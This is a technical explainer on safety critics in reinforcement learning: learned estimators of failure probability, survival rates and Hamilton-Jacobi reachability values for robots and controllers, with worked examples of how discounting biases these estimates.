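# Safety critics: estimating the probability that an agent will eventually enter a failure set

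## What a safety critic estimates

A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely or how close a future failure is. Its input is the agent's present state and often an action the agent is about to take. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. There, a "critic" estimates future reward, while an "actor" picks the actions. A safety critic makes a similar estimate for collisions, falls, explosions or anything else its designers want to avoid. Engineers use its output to block an action, to hand control to a backup controller, or to shape the agent's training.

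Suppose a humanoid robot has just tripped. Its torso is tipping forward, but only its feet touch the ground. A fall detector correctly gives no signal, because the robot has not fallen yet, and by the time it does signal, it is too late to act. A predictor has to react while the outcome is still unknown, so even defining the correct answer is hard. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *SafeFall*, when they built a fall predictor for the Unitree G1, a full-sized humanoid. A recoverable stumble turns into a certain fall gradually, with no single instant to mark. They simulated 81,920 runs with shoves, slips, trips, delays and faulty sensors, and worked backwards from the moment of impact. They labelled the last 100 milliseconds as falling and the first two thirds of the run as safe, and left the stretch between out of the training. The labels come from hindsight, but the predictor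 has to reproduce them from what the robot's sensors show before the impact.

### The basic terms

Most work on safety critics describes the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this model in full. Four of the terms below come from the model, and the failure set is added for safety.

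- A state, s ∈ S, is one of the situations the agent can be in. For a humanoid it might hold the tilt of the pelvis and the angle and speed of every joint.
- An action, a ∈ A, is what the agent can do in one time step, such as setting a target position for each of its joints.
- A policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent acts: it gives the probability of each action in each state.
- The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It depends on nothing earlier than s, which is what "Markov" means.
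- The failure set, F = {s : ℓ(s) < 0}, holds the states that count as failure. Here ℓ is the safety margin, a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice.

The designer's choice of failure set changes the agent's behaviour. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) bases its failure set on a protected region where a person might stand. The humanoid kept its balance and stayed clear of the region after a light push, but after a strong push it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. If the failure set had been "the robot is on the floor", the second result would have counted as a failure.

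A value function sums up the future from a state in one number. In ordinary reinforcement learning it is the expected total reward when the agent starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks the weight of each reward for every step it lies in the future. The sum has a useful property: everything after the first term is again a value, the value of the next state. The Bellman equation states this:

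V^π(s) = E( r + γV^π(s′) )

If a designer replaces the reward with a signal of failure, the same method produces a safety critic. Many critics score a state together with an action, and this function is written Q. A function of the state alone can rank the available actions only with a model of where each action leads. *EigenSafe* (2025), a framework for probabilistic safety assessment, defines its Q function as the probability of staying safe given the first state and the first action, with a fixed policy choosing every later action.

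### Learning from one step to the next

An engineer could estimate a value by running the policy many times from every state and averaging the results. Temporal-difference learning is cheaper, because it gets an update out of each single step. After the agent moves from s to s′, the learner nudges the old estimate towards the reward plus the estimate at the new state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η( r + γV(s′) − V(s) )

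The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the critic's estimate toward its target. Suppose a critic estimates a failure probability of 0.2 for a robot's current state, the robot takes a step without falling, and the critic estimates 0.6 for the next state. With η = 0.1 and no discounting, the first estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.24, even though the robot did not fall.

This is bootstrapping, because the target of the update is itself an estimate. An actual fall affects the estimate for the state just before it, then the estimate for the state before that, and errors spread backwards in the same way.

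Two techniques keep training stable when the critic is a neural network. The first is a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, signal, next state) that are sampled in random batches during training. A rare unsafe transition can then be used in many updates, and a long run of nearly identical samples does not dominate training. The second is a target network, a copy of the critic that lags behind the original and supplies the estimate at s′. Without it, every update to the critic would also shift the target of that update. Zhang and colleagues use both. They move the copy a small fraction of the way towards the current critic at each update, and they keep a large buffer so that unsafe and borderline transitions stay available while the policy changes.

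### Failure under this policy, and failure under every policy

A dangerous state can mean one from which the agent will fail if it keeps acting as it does now, or one from which it can no longer avoid failure, however it acts. People often confuse the two.

The two questions can have different answers, as an example used in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows. A car drives towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at no more than 10 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/20 metres to stop, so a crash is avoidable exactly when the obstacle is at least that far away. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 20 metres. If the obstacle is 30 metres ahead, a policy that brakes as hard as possible stops 10 metres short of it. A policy that never brakes harder than 5 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort, needs 40 metres and crashes. For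 this gentler policy, the answer to the first question is yes, because the car will crash, and the answer to the second is no, because a crash is still avoidable. If the obstacle is only 15 metres ahead, both answers are yes because every policy crashes, even though the car still has a margin of 15 metres.

The states from which a given policy stays safe are a subset of the states from which some policy can avoid failure. Yang and colleagues prove this, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes the larger set as the union of these subsets over all policies. A correct prediction that the current policy will stay safe therefore implies that failure is avoidable, but a correct prediction that it will fail doesn't imply that every other policy would fail too. A correct prediction that failure is still avoidable means only that the best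 policy would avoid it, which is of little use to an agent that doesn't have such a policy.

The gap between a policy's own safe region and the largest possible one depends on the policy. When Yang and colleagues trained a braking policy by reinforcement learning, early versions crashed from many states where full braking would have prevented a crash. The policy's safe region came close to the largest possible one only after long training. The failure probabilities that a critic of the current policy must estimate therefore change during training.

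The same gap appears in simulations of a real robot. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) pushed a simulated Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 metres tall, while it ran an ordinary standing controller. Their predictor flagged the coming falls an average of 1.17 seconds ahead. When they switched at that moment to a controller with a built-in fall-prevention strategy, 97% of the runs that would have ended in a fall did not. The warnings were right about the first controller, but nearly all of the falls were avoidable. The 97% figure would probably be lower for a walking robot, since Digit was standing still.

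The same caution applies to SafeFall. Its protective routine takes over only when the predictor detects a fall that Meng and colleagues call unavoidable, but their labels record falls under a single walking controller. The difference between an unavoidable fall and a fall under that controller hardly matters 100 milliseconds before impact, though it would matter with a longer warning.

There are also states in which the agent has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) maps them for a simple running model, a point mass on a springy leg. The model's state is a single number, the normalised height at the top of each hop, and its action is the angle at which the leg lands. Below a height of 0.675, every available angle leads to a lower hop or an immediate fall. The runner may take several more steps, but it is "doomed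 to fail". Control theorists use the term "backward reachable tube of the failure set" for all states from which failure within the horizon cannot be avoided.

Heim and Spröwitz could simulate every combination of height and angle because their model is so small, but this approach does not scale. According to Ganai and colleagues, classical grid methods have in practice handled systems of at most six dimensions, because the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A humanoid has dozens. This growth in computation is the main reason for learning the function instead of computing it.

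When the environment or the policy is noisy, most states carry some probability of failure whatever the agent does. The second question then changes from whether failure can still be avoided to how low the best policy can keep its probability. The length of the horizon also matters, because a small risk per step adds up over a long run.

### Three quantities a critic can learn

| Quantity | Label at each step | What the critic returns |
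|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1 if the state is in the failure set, otherwise 0 | A number from 0 to 1: the chance of entering the failure set within the horizon |
| Reachability value | The safety margin, for example metres to the nearest obstacle | The lowest margin still to come; below zero means failure |
| Distribution of future cost | A cost, which can grow with the severity of the harm | The possible totals of future cost, each with its probability |

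The first two can refer either to a given policy or to the safest one. *When World Models Lie* (2026), for instance, defines the reachability value under the safest policy, so a negative value means the system will fail even under that policy.

In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s with the obstacle 30 metres ahead, and its policy is to brake fully. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the road is wet, which halves the braking force. On a dry road the car stops 10 metres short, and on a wet one it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The failure probability is 0.1, and it would be the same if the wet-road crash happened at walking pace. A distributional critic distinguishes these two crashes because it predicts the whole distribution of future cost. With impact speed as the cost, it predicts 0 m/s with probability 0.9 and 10 m/s with probability 0.1. The mean is 1 m/s, but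 the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 10 m/s. Risk analysts call this tail average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

The reachability value is most informative when the world is predictable. It measures how many metres the car clears the obstacle by, so it can register a near miss, which a label of 0 or 1 cannot. When outcomes depend on chance, it can mislead. The lowest margin is +10 metres on the dry road and, if the equations let the car continue past the obstacle, −10 metres on the wet one. The average is +8 metres, which looks safe despite a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Ganai and colleagues warn that a reachability critic trained in a random environment learns an average of this kind, and they judge it unfit for constraints that must never be violated.

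### Where the idea came from

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, gave the first of the three quantities its modern form. Their example was a chemical plant where the reward is the yield and some temperatures and pressures cause an explosion. A designer could attach a large negative reward to the explosion, but would then have to weigh lives against yield on one scale, and would still not know how probable the explosion was. Earlier work on risk had mostly looked at the variance of the reward or its worst values, but Geibel and Wysotzki pointed out that a policy can reliably lead to disaster with very little variance.

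Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) defined risk as the probability of ever entering an "error state" under a given policy. They showed that standard learning methods can estimate this probability because it is a value function. If an episode receives a single signal of 1 when it ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected total is the probability of failure. In a small grid world where 21% of moves went astray, ignoring risk raised the policy's average value from 0.442 to 0.46, but the risk at two ordinary squares then exceeded the permitted 0.13. They also tested the method on a simulated feed tank for a distillation column.

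*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described a new problem that came with deep networks. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops producing examples of it, so the examples drop out of the replay buffer, the network forgets, and the agent causes the catastrophe again. To prevent this, Lipton and colleagues trained a separate "fear model" to classify whether a catastrophe would occur within the next k steps, and subtracted its output from the agent's learning target. Half of each batch used to train the fear model came from a permanent store of states that had preceded catastrophes, however rare catastrophes were, so its output is better read as a danger score than as a frequency.

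The choice of k mattered a good deal. In some early runs with a small k on Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the fear model learned to recognise states from which failure was already certain. It gave a warning only for the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to correct. Lipton and colleagues settled on k = 20 for that task.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy alongside the task policy to return the robot to its starting position. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the reset policy's critic estimates the probability that the robot can get back. When a proposed action scores below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the robot executes it. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing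 learning. The critic's estimate comes closer to measuring whether failure is still avoidable, but only for one particular recovery policy. *Leave no Trace* acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether any policy at all could recover from a given state.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) popularized the name "safety critic" with a critic that estimates the failure probability of one specific policy. The term has since broadened to include the "optimal safety critic" of Zhang and colleagues, which estimates the worst harm that even the best policy cannot prevent. Anyone comparing the scores of two safety critics therefore has to check first which policy each one assumes.

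## Learning failure probability as a value function

If an agent is already in the failure set, its probability of failing is 1. If it isn't, that probability is the average of the failure probabilities at the states it might reach next:

q(s) = 1 if s ∈ F, otherwise q(s) = E( q(s′) )

Outside the failure set, the probability of eventual failure equals the average of that probability at the next state, taken over the actions the policy might take and the states each action might lead to. This is a Bellman equation whose only signal comes from the failure set, where the probability is 1.

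Geibel and Wysotzki came to this idea from reinforcement learning, but control theorists know the same recursion from stochastic reachability, the study of how likely a noisy system is to enter a given set of states. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) is the standard treatment. Its running example is a controller that has to keep several rooms within a temperature range but can run only one heater at a time.

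They fix a horizon of N steps and work backwards. At the last step the failure probability W_N(s) is 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it. For every earlier step k,

W_k(s) = 1 if s ∈ F, otherwise W_k(s) = E( W_{k+1}(s′) )

and W_0(s) is exactly the chance of failing within N steps from s. Abate and colleagues also derive the mirror image, the probability of staying safe. It is the expected value of a product with one factor per step, 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it isn't, so a single unsafe step makes the whole product 0. The two recursions always add up to 1.

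The failure probability under the safest policy is computed by taking the minimum over actions at each step instead of averaging over the policy's actions. The resulting policy can depend on how much time is left. A policy that attains the minimum always exists when the set of actions is finite, but may not exist otherwise.

When states are continuous, each W_k has a value at infinitely many points. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) lists gridding and semidefinite programming among the usual approximations. A safety critic is another approximation, made by fitting a neural network to sampled transitions.

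### Too many solutions

Many agents run without a fixed horizon, and the recursion then no longer determines the failure probability. For example, if a robot has parked and can no longer fail, its state leads only to itself, so the equation becomes q(s) = q(s), which every number satisfies. Setting q = 1 everywhere is always a solution, even when some states are safe forever.

If the network starts training with an estimate of 0.3 for the parked robot, the target of every update is also 0.3, so the error is zero and the estimate never changes. Bootstrapping then carries this false estimate back to every state from which the robot might park.

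The probability of ever failing is the smallest non-negative solution of the recursion. Applying the recursion n times to a function that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere gives the probability of failing within n steps, which rises towards the probability of ever failing as n grows. Any other non-negative solution is at least as large as the starting function, and averaging preserves this order, so the solution is also at least as large as the limit.

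The same argument is useful in verification. A non-negative function is an upper bound on the true failure probability if it is at least 1 in the failure set and, everywhere else, at least as large as its own expected value one step later. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) states that proving a system safe with at least a required probability takes such an upper bound. The constant 1 meets these conditions, but it shows only that the probability of staying safe is at least 0.

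If every run is certain to end, either in failure or in a terminal state whose value the designer sets to 0, the ambiguity disappears. Otherwise the equation must be modified, and reinforcement learning methods usually do this by adding a discount factor.

### What a discounted critic learns

The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues follows the recursion

Q(s, a) = 1 if s ∈ F, otherwise Q(s, a) = γE( Q(s′, a′) )

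They introduced γ to limit how far back a failure signal travels. It also leaves only one bounded solution, because each application of the recursion shrinks the gap between any two bounded candidates to at most γ times its size. For the parked robot, the equation becomes q = γq, so q = 0.

With discounting, the critic learns E(γ^N) rather than the probability of failure, where N is the number of steps until the first failure. A run that fails contributes γ^N, and a run that never fails contributes 0. Srinivasan and colleagues describe their critic as estimating the true probability of failure, though they also use the more careful phrase "cumulative discounted probability of failure".

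The difference can be large. Suppose an agent runs a constant risk p of failing at each step. The chance that it first fails at step n is p(1 − p)^(n−1), and summing the discounted terms gives

E(γ^N) = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.99 the score is about 0.09. Yet this agent has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, and it will fail eventually with certainty. Three quite different situations, this one included, get the same score:

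| Situation | Score with γ = 0.99 | Chance of failing within 1,000 steps | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% risk at every step | 0.09 | 63% | 100% |
| Certain failure after 240 steps | 0.09 | 100% | 100% |
| 9.1% risk at the next step, safe forever after | 0.09 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The score can't be converted back into a probability, because it combines how likely a failure is with how soon it comes. It can even rank the option more likely to fail as the safer one. A certain failure 300 steps away scores 0.049, while a 6% risk at the next step with no risk afterwards scores 0.059, so a safety filter that selects the lower score would choose the certain failure.

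The score E(γ^N) is exactly the probability that the agent fails before a clock stops, if the clock has probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step. This differs from the probability that the agent ever fails. With γ = 0.99 the clock runs for 100 steps on average, so a danger spread over 1,000 steps adds little to the score. Raising γ to 0.9999 raises the score of the agent in the first row from 0.09 to 0.91. But it also makes the bound on errors accumulated through bootstrapping 100 times larger, because that bound grows with 1/(1 − γ).

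For some tasks the distortion is small. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, study agents whose failures follow soon after the point of no return. A car that can no longer avoid a pedestrian will hit the pedestrian within the time it needs to stop. They charge a penalty C at every step after a failure and ask how large it must be for the best policy always to prefer a safe action. In a deterministic world where failure comes at most H steps after the point of no return, it is enough that

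C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the required penalty is only about 0.11 for H = 10, the look-ahead that Thomas and colleagues used in their experiments. For H = 240 it is about 10, and for H = 1,000 about 23,000. A discounted critic is therefore easier to defend for a falling robot than for slow damage, such as a leak or a battery that overheats over hours.

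The direction of the error also depends on which event the critic discounts. A discounted failure probability is never above the true one, so it can make a state look safer than it is. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, instead discount the probability of success, meaning that the agent reaches a goal without entering the failure set first. Their estimate is also too low, but underestimating success is cautious, and they prove that the estimate is a lower bound on the true success probability. On long tasks, the bound becomes too low to be useful.

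To correct for this, Pan and colleagues train a second network to predict the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal, and divide the score by it. In FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice, the corrected estimates were much closer to the true probabilities, but they are no longer guaranteed to be lower bounds. In principle, the same division would correct a discounted failure score, but the second network would then have to learn from failed runs, which are usually scarce.

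### Keeping the horizon and adding a clock

The more direct remedy is to go back to a fixed horizon and give the critic the remaining time as an extra input. The critic then estimates a well-defined probability, such as the probability of a failure in the next 20 seconds, and a single network can do this for every horizon up to the longest one used in training.

Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, show how to fit the probability of staying safe into ordinary reinforcement learning. The difficulty is that this probability is the expectation of a product, whereas standard methods maximise the expectation of a sum. Taking logarithms, the usual way to turn products into sums, fails here because the probability of being safe at step k must be conditional on having been safe at all earlier steps, so its logarithm is not a function of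 the state at step k alone. Including the whole history in the state would work, but the state would grow with every step.

Their solution adds the time left to the state. An episode ends when the time runs out or the agent fails. The reward is 1 at the last step if the agent is still safe, and 0 in all other cases. The total reward is therefore 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, so its expected value is exactly the probability of staying safe. No discount is necessary because every episode ends.

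A single reward at the end of a long episode gives the network very little to learn from, so Hoshino and Nakahira add a term to the training loss. For a system with known equations of motion and known noise, the true safety probability satisfies a partial differential equation, which states that the expected change in the probability is zero as time passes and the state moves under the best action. The added term penalises the network wherever it violates this equation, including at states the agent has never visited. Another term fixes the values at the boundaries, which are 0 at the edge of the failure set and 1 (smoothed slightly near that edge) when the time has run out.

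The experiment used a two-dimensional system with an unstable balance point, a horizon of 2 time units, and eight repeated training runs. An ordinary deep Q-network, trained only on the final reward, often failed to find a safe policy. The version with the equation found one with fewer samples and learned about as fast as a network with a hand-designed reward for distance from danger. It still estimated the safety probability over 2 time units accurately when trained only on episodes of 1 or 1.5 units, and it encountered fewer failures during training. Giving the equation too much weight made training unstable.

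This is a small test, and the method requires the equations of motion, which most users of learned critics don't have. *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (2024) applies the method to a harder control problem, a car sliding through a turn, using the same extra loss term.

Pan and colleagues also faced sparse feedback. Their plain probability recursion gives feedback only at the goal, and policies trained with it reached the goal safely in 32% to 47% of runs on four simulated tasks. A variant with graded feedback away from the goal raised the success rate to 78% to 94% with the same training budget.

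### The long-run survival rate

The designer has to choose the length of a fixed horizon, and the choice can be arbitrary for a machine that is meant to run indefinitely. Without a horizon, the probability of failure is usually 100% from every state, because a noisy system will usually fail eventually, and the critic then cannot compare states. *EigenSafe*, by Jang, Park and colleagues, instead measures how fast the probability of survival decays.

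Let Z(t, s) be the probability that an agent starting in state s is still safe after t steps. Z(0, s) is 1 for every safe state and 0 for every failed state. The operator T replaces a function's value at each safe state with its expected value at the next state, and sets its value at failed states to 0. Applying T to Z(0, ·) t times gives Z(t, ·).

T is a linear operator, which means that applying it to a weighted sum of functions gives the same weighted sum of the results. Like a matrix, it has eigenfunctions, functions that it only rescales: Tφ = λφ. Repeated application multiplies each one by its own factor λ every time, so the one with the largest factor comes to dominate:

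Z(t, s) ≈ c · φ(s) · λ^t

The constant c is the same for all states. The dominant eigenvalue λ lies between 0 and 1 and describes the policy as a whole. It is the long-run fraction of runs that survive one more step, among those that have survived so far. The eigenfunction φ(s) gives the relative safety of each state.

For example, a robot might have two safe states, balanced and tilted. When balanced, it stays balanced with probability 0.9 and otherwise starts to tilt. When tilted, it recovers with probability 0.3, stays tilted with probability 0.35 and falls with probability 0.35. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.95, and the eigenfunction is 1 for balanced and 0.5 for tilted. After 20 steps, the robot has not fallen in 39% of runs that started balanced and 19% of those that started tilted. Both figures then shrink by 5% per step, and their ratio stays at two to one. The probability of eventually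 falling is 100% from either state, so it can't be used to compare the states or to tell how quickly the robot is likely to fall.

To compare actions as well, Jang and colleagues use a function ψ(s, a) with the same eigenvalue. They train it, together with a learned number λ, on recorded transitions by minimising

average of ( ψ(s′, a′) − λψ(s, a) )² + ( max ψ − 1 )²

where ψ(s′, a′) counts as 0 if s′ is a failure. The first term enforces the eigenvalue equation. The second keeps the largest value near 1, because otherwise ψ = 0 would be a perfect solution.

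Other eigenfunctions also satisfy the equation, so the loss alone doesn't single out the dominant one. The argument for convergence relies on power iteration, a matrix method that repeatedly applies the operator and rescales the result. For the two-state robot, if both values start at 1, the tilted state's value falls to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.51, then settles at 0.5. An optional third term penalises negative values, since every other real eigenfunction is negative somewhere.

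The scores are relative, so a ψ of 0.5 means half the long-run survival chance of the safest state and action. Computing an actual probability also requires c and λ, and small errors in λ compound with each step. With c and φ(s) both equal to 1, the probability of surviving 1,000 steps is 37% if λ is 0.999 and 61% if λ is 0.9995.

### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

In reinforcement learning, the natural constraint is to keep the policy's eigenvalue λ above a target. But λ is a property of the whole policy, so there is no direct way to adjust a single action to improve it. Jang and colleagues prove that the constraint is equivalent to requiring, at each step, that the expected ψ at the next state be at least the target times the current ψ. They enforce this condition with a penalty whose weight adapts during training. Their target was 1.0, which a noisy system can meet only if it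 never fails, so in practice the constraint steadily pushes the policy towards safety.

Jang and colleagues tested EigenSafe on four simulated tasks with episodes of 200 or 400 steps. A running cheetah had to keep its body low, a hopper had to keep its body high, a lunar lander had to stay within limits on speed, tilt and position, and a four-legged robot had to carry a ball on a plate. They compared EigenSafe with an unconstrained learner and with RESPO and EFPPO, two methods that handle safety by other means. The results come from five test episodes at each of the last three evaluations of four training runs. EigenSafe had the best balance of reward and time to first failure on all four tasks. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the critic's greater accuracy. That is plausible, but the experiment measured reward and failures and did not compare predicted with observed survival.

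In the second experiment, a real UR3 robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. A spill or a collision counted as failure. The training data were 150 successful and 203 failed demonstrations, with at least 50 examples of each of four kinds of failure. The critic's input was a 776-number summary of two camera images and the arm's position. At each step, the arm's policy, trained by imitation, generated 50 possible actions. The critic ranked them, and the arm carried out the tenth-ranked one.

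Success and safety generally rose with the critic's score, but choosing the tenth-ranked action worked better than choosing the top-ranked one. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the risk that the top-ranked action is unlike anything in the demonstrations, in which case the critic's score means little. With the tenth-ranked action, the arm also outperformed a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. In one unfiltered run, the score dropped when the gripper took a poor hold of the bowl, before any almonds fell. Each setting had only 20 trials, so at a true success rate of 80%, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, and the smaller differences between settings may be chance.

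### Where the assumptions fail

The approximation for Z needs two conditions on how the agent moves. The first is irreducibility, which means that from any safe state, the agent has some chance of reaching the neighbourhood of any other safe state before it fails. Jang and colleagues consider this a mild condition for real robots, because noise can move them throughout the connected safe region.

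Many tasks include steps that cannot be undone, though. In their own experiment, for example, almonds in the pan do not return to the bowl. A robot might be able to stay on a platform, where it survives each time step with probability 0.98, or move down to a ledge it cannot climb back from, where that probability is 0.90. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.98, and the eigenfunction is 0 everywhere on the ledge. This is correct in the very long run, because the chance of surviving on the ledge becomes negligible relative to the chance of surviving on the platform. But the critic would score every position on the ledge 0, so it could not help the robot tell good footholds from bad ones where the robot most needs that information.

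The other condition is a spectral gap, meaning that no other eigenvalue is as large as the dominant one in absolute value. Irreducibility alone does not guarantee this. Jang and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that alternates between two states and fails half the time at each step. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, which are equal in absolute value. The survival curves are unaffected in this example because the two states are equally dangerous. But if the agent survives the step out of one state with probability 0.9 and out of the other with probability 0.4, the ratio of their survival probabilities keeps alternating between 2.25 and 1 as the number of steps grows, so no single number describes their relative safety. A walking gait is close to such a cycle, although noise in the timing of the steps would make it less regular.

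A narrow gap between the first two eigenvalues causes a milder version of the problem. The influence of the second eigenfunction fades like the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first, raised to the power t. If the eigenvalues are 0.999 and 0.998, two thirds of that influence remains after 400 steps, the length of the longest simulated episodes. For a task that short, the fixed-horizon probability is more relevant, and the first eigenfunction may rank states differently than that probability does.

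Jang and colleagues also report that the critic can overestimate the safety of some regions while it and the policy are still learning together. Throughout training, the critic depends on having enough examples of failure.

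## Learning the worst safety margin still to come

If the designer can measure the distance to failure, a critic can learn from every state the agent visits, not just from the rare failures. The critic then learns the reachability value, which is the worst safety margin still to come. The theory behind it is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control engineering that existed before it was used in reinforcement learning.

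### The value and its recursion

*CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots with different bodies, gives the standard definition for a system without randomness:

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) )

Here s_t is the state after t steps, and V(s) is the smallest safety margin the agent reaches when it starts from s and acts as safely as it can. The states where V(s) is negative are exactly the backward reachable tube.

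The braking car needs 20 metres to stop, so V = 10 when the obstacle is 30 metres ahead. When the obstacle is 15 metres ahead, the current margin is +15 but V = −5, provided the equations let the car continue past the obstacle. A distance sensor can measure the current margin, but the critic has to estimate V.

The value satisfies a recursion:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The worst margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state onward. The safest policy picks the action that leads to the highest V(s′). For a fixed policy, there is no maximum over actions, so V^π(s) = min{ ℓ(s), V^π(s′) }. The same recursions apply when a learned simulator supplies the next state.

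In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type, which gives the theory its name. With a finite horizon, and f(s, a) for the direction in which the state moves, it is

0 = min{ ℓ(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of ∇V · f(s, a) }

At every state, one of the two terms is zero and the other is not negative. Either the current safety margin is the worst one, or the value stays constant along the best path.

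Any margin function with the right sign gives the same tube, so designers have a lot of freedom in choosing one. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, designed a margin for a car swerving around an obstacle on a slippery road, where it can hit the obstacle or spin. They computed one margin from the gap between rectangles representing the car and the obstacle, and another from the car's sideslip and rate of turn. They divided each by a typical size and combined them with a smooth version of the minimum, which is never higher than the smaller of the two. With a critic trained on recorded data from extreme driving, their controller reached its goal more often and kept larger margins than the baselines, both in simulation and on a real vehicle.

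### Why a network needs more help than a grid

For a small system, a computer can solve the recursion on a grid of states. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual scheme, which starts with V = ℓ at every grid point and repeatedly applies the recursion to all of them, interpolating when the next state falls between points. After k sweeps, each value is the worst margin over the next k steps. The values fall until they converge.

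At 100 points per dimension, such a grid has a trillion points for a six-dimensional system, which is about the practical limit. An 18-dimensional system would need 10³⁶ points.

A neural network avoids the grid but loses the starting point V = ℓ. The scheme works because it starts there, and other starting points can give wrong answers. Suppose no state has a margin below −1, but the network predicts −100 everywhere. The recursion returns min{ ℓ(s), −100 } = −100, so the error never shrinks. Akametalu and colleagues point out that any sufficiently low constant solves the recursion.

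This recursion lacks contraction, the steady shrinking of the gap between any two candidates, which discounting gave the failure-probability critic. Contraction would guarantee convergence from any starting point. Here the recursion leaves the constants −100 and −200 unchanged, so the gap between them never shrinks. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) describes the same defect in the yes-or-no version of the recursion, and keeps that version by using the fact that safety is binary. Most other work adds a discount factor.

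### A certain crash that scores as safe

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the equation that most reachability critics still use:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Discounting again leaves a single solution, and ordinary Q-learning can search for it. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which uses multi-step targets for humanoids, explains that γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current margin counts. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true value.

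Fisac and colleagues checked their Q-learning results against analytic and numerical solutions and then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions.

For any γ below 1, though, the solution is too optimistic. Suppose the margin is 1 until a crash that no action can prevent, and −1 at the crash. The true value is −1 from the start. One step before the crash, the discounted value is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ, and n steps before it,

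V = 1 − 2γⁿ

This value becomes positive once γⁿ falls below one half. With γ = 0.9, the critic scores a state as safe when it is 7 steps from a certain crash. The same error occurs at 69 steps with γ = 0.99 and at 693 steps with γ = 0.999. For a controller that acts 50 times per second, 69 steps take 1.4 seconds.

The error is always in this direction because the right side of the equation averages ℓ(s) with a number that is never larger than ℓ(s), which can only give a higher result than the plain recursion. If an exact solution gives a negative score, the agent is therefore certain to fail eventually, but a positive score doesn't rule out failure in the distant future.

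Discounting also makes the critic's warning depend on the size of the margin, not just its sign. If the margin before the crash is 4 instead of 1, the value is 4 − 5γⁿ, and with γ = 0.99 it is already positive 23 steps before the crash. If the designer caps the margin at 0.1, the score is still negative 238 steps before the crash. A low cap gives a longer warning, but the critic then no longer distinguishes a comfortable state from a barely safe one. Engineers can also raise γ gradually towards 1 during training, or treat any score below some positive threshold as dangerous, though the threshold also blocks some safe states.

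### Discounting the margin itself

In 2018, Akametalu and colleagues rejected the more obvious idea of discounting each future margin and taking the lowest result. Discounting is supposed to make distant events matter less, but it shrinks positive margins towards zero, so the minimum over time favours the most distant ones. They instead subtracted the largest possible margin, L, before discounting, so that every term was zero or negative, and added it back at the end. In the crash example with L = 1, this again gives 1 − 2γⁿ and the same false sense of safety.

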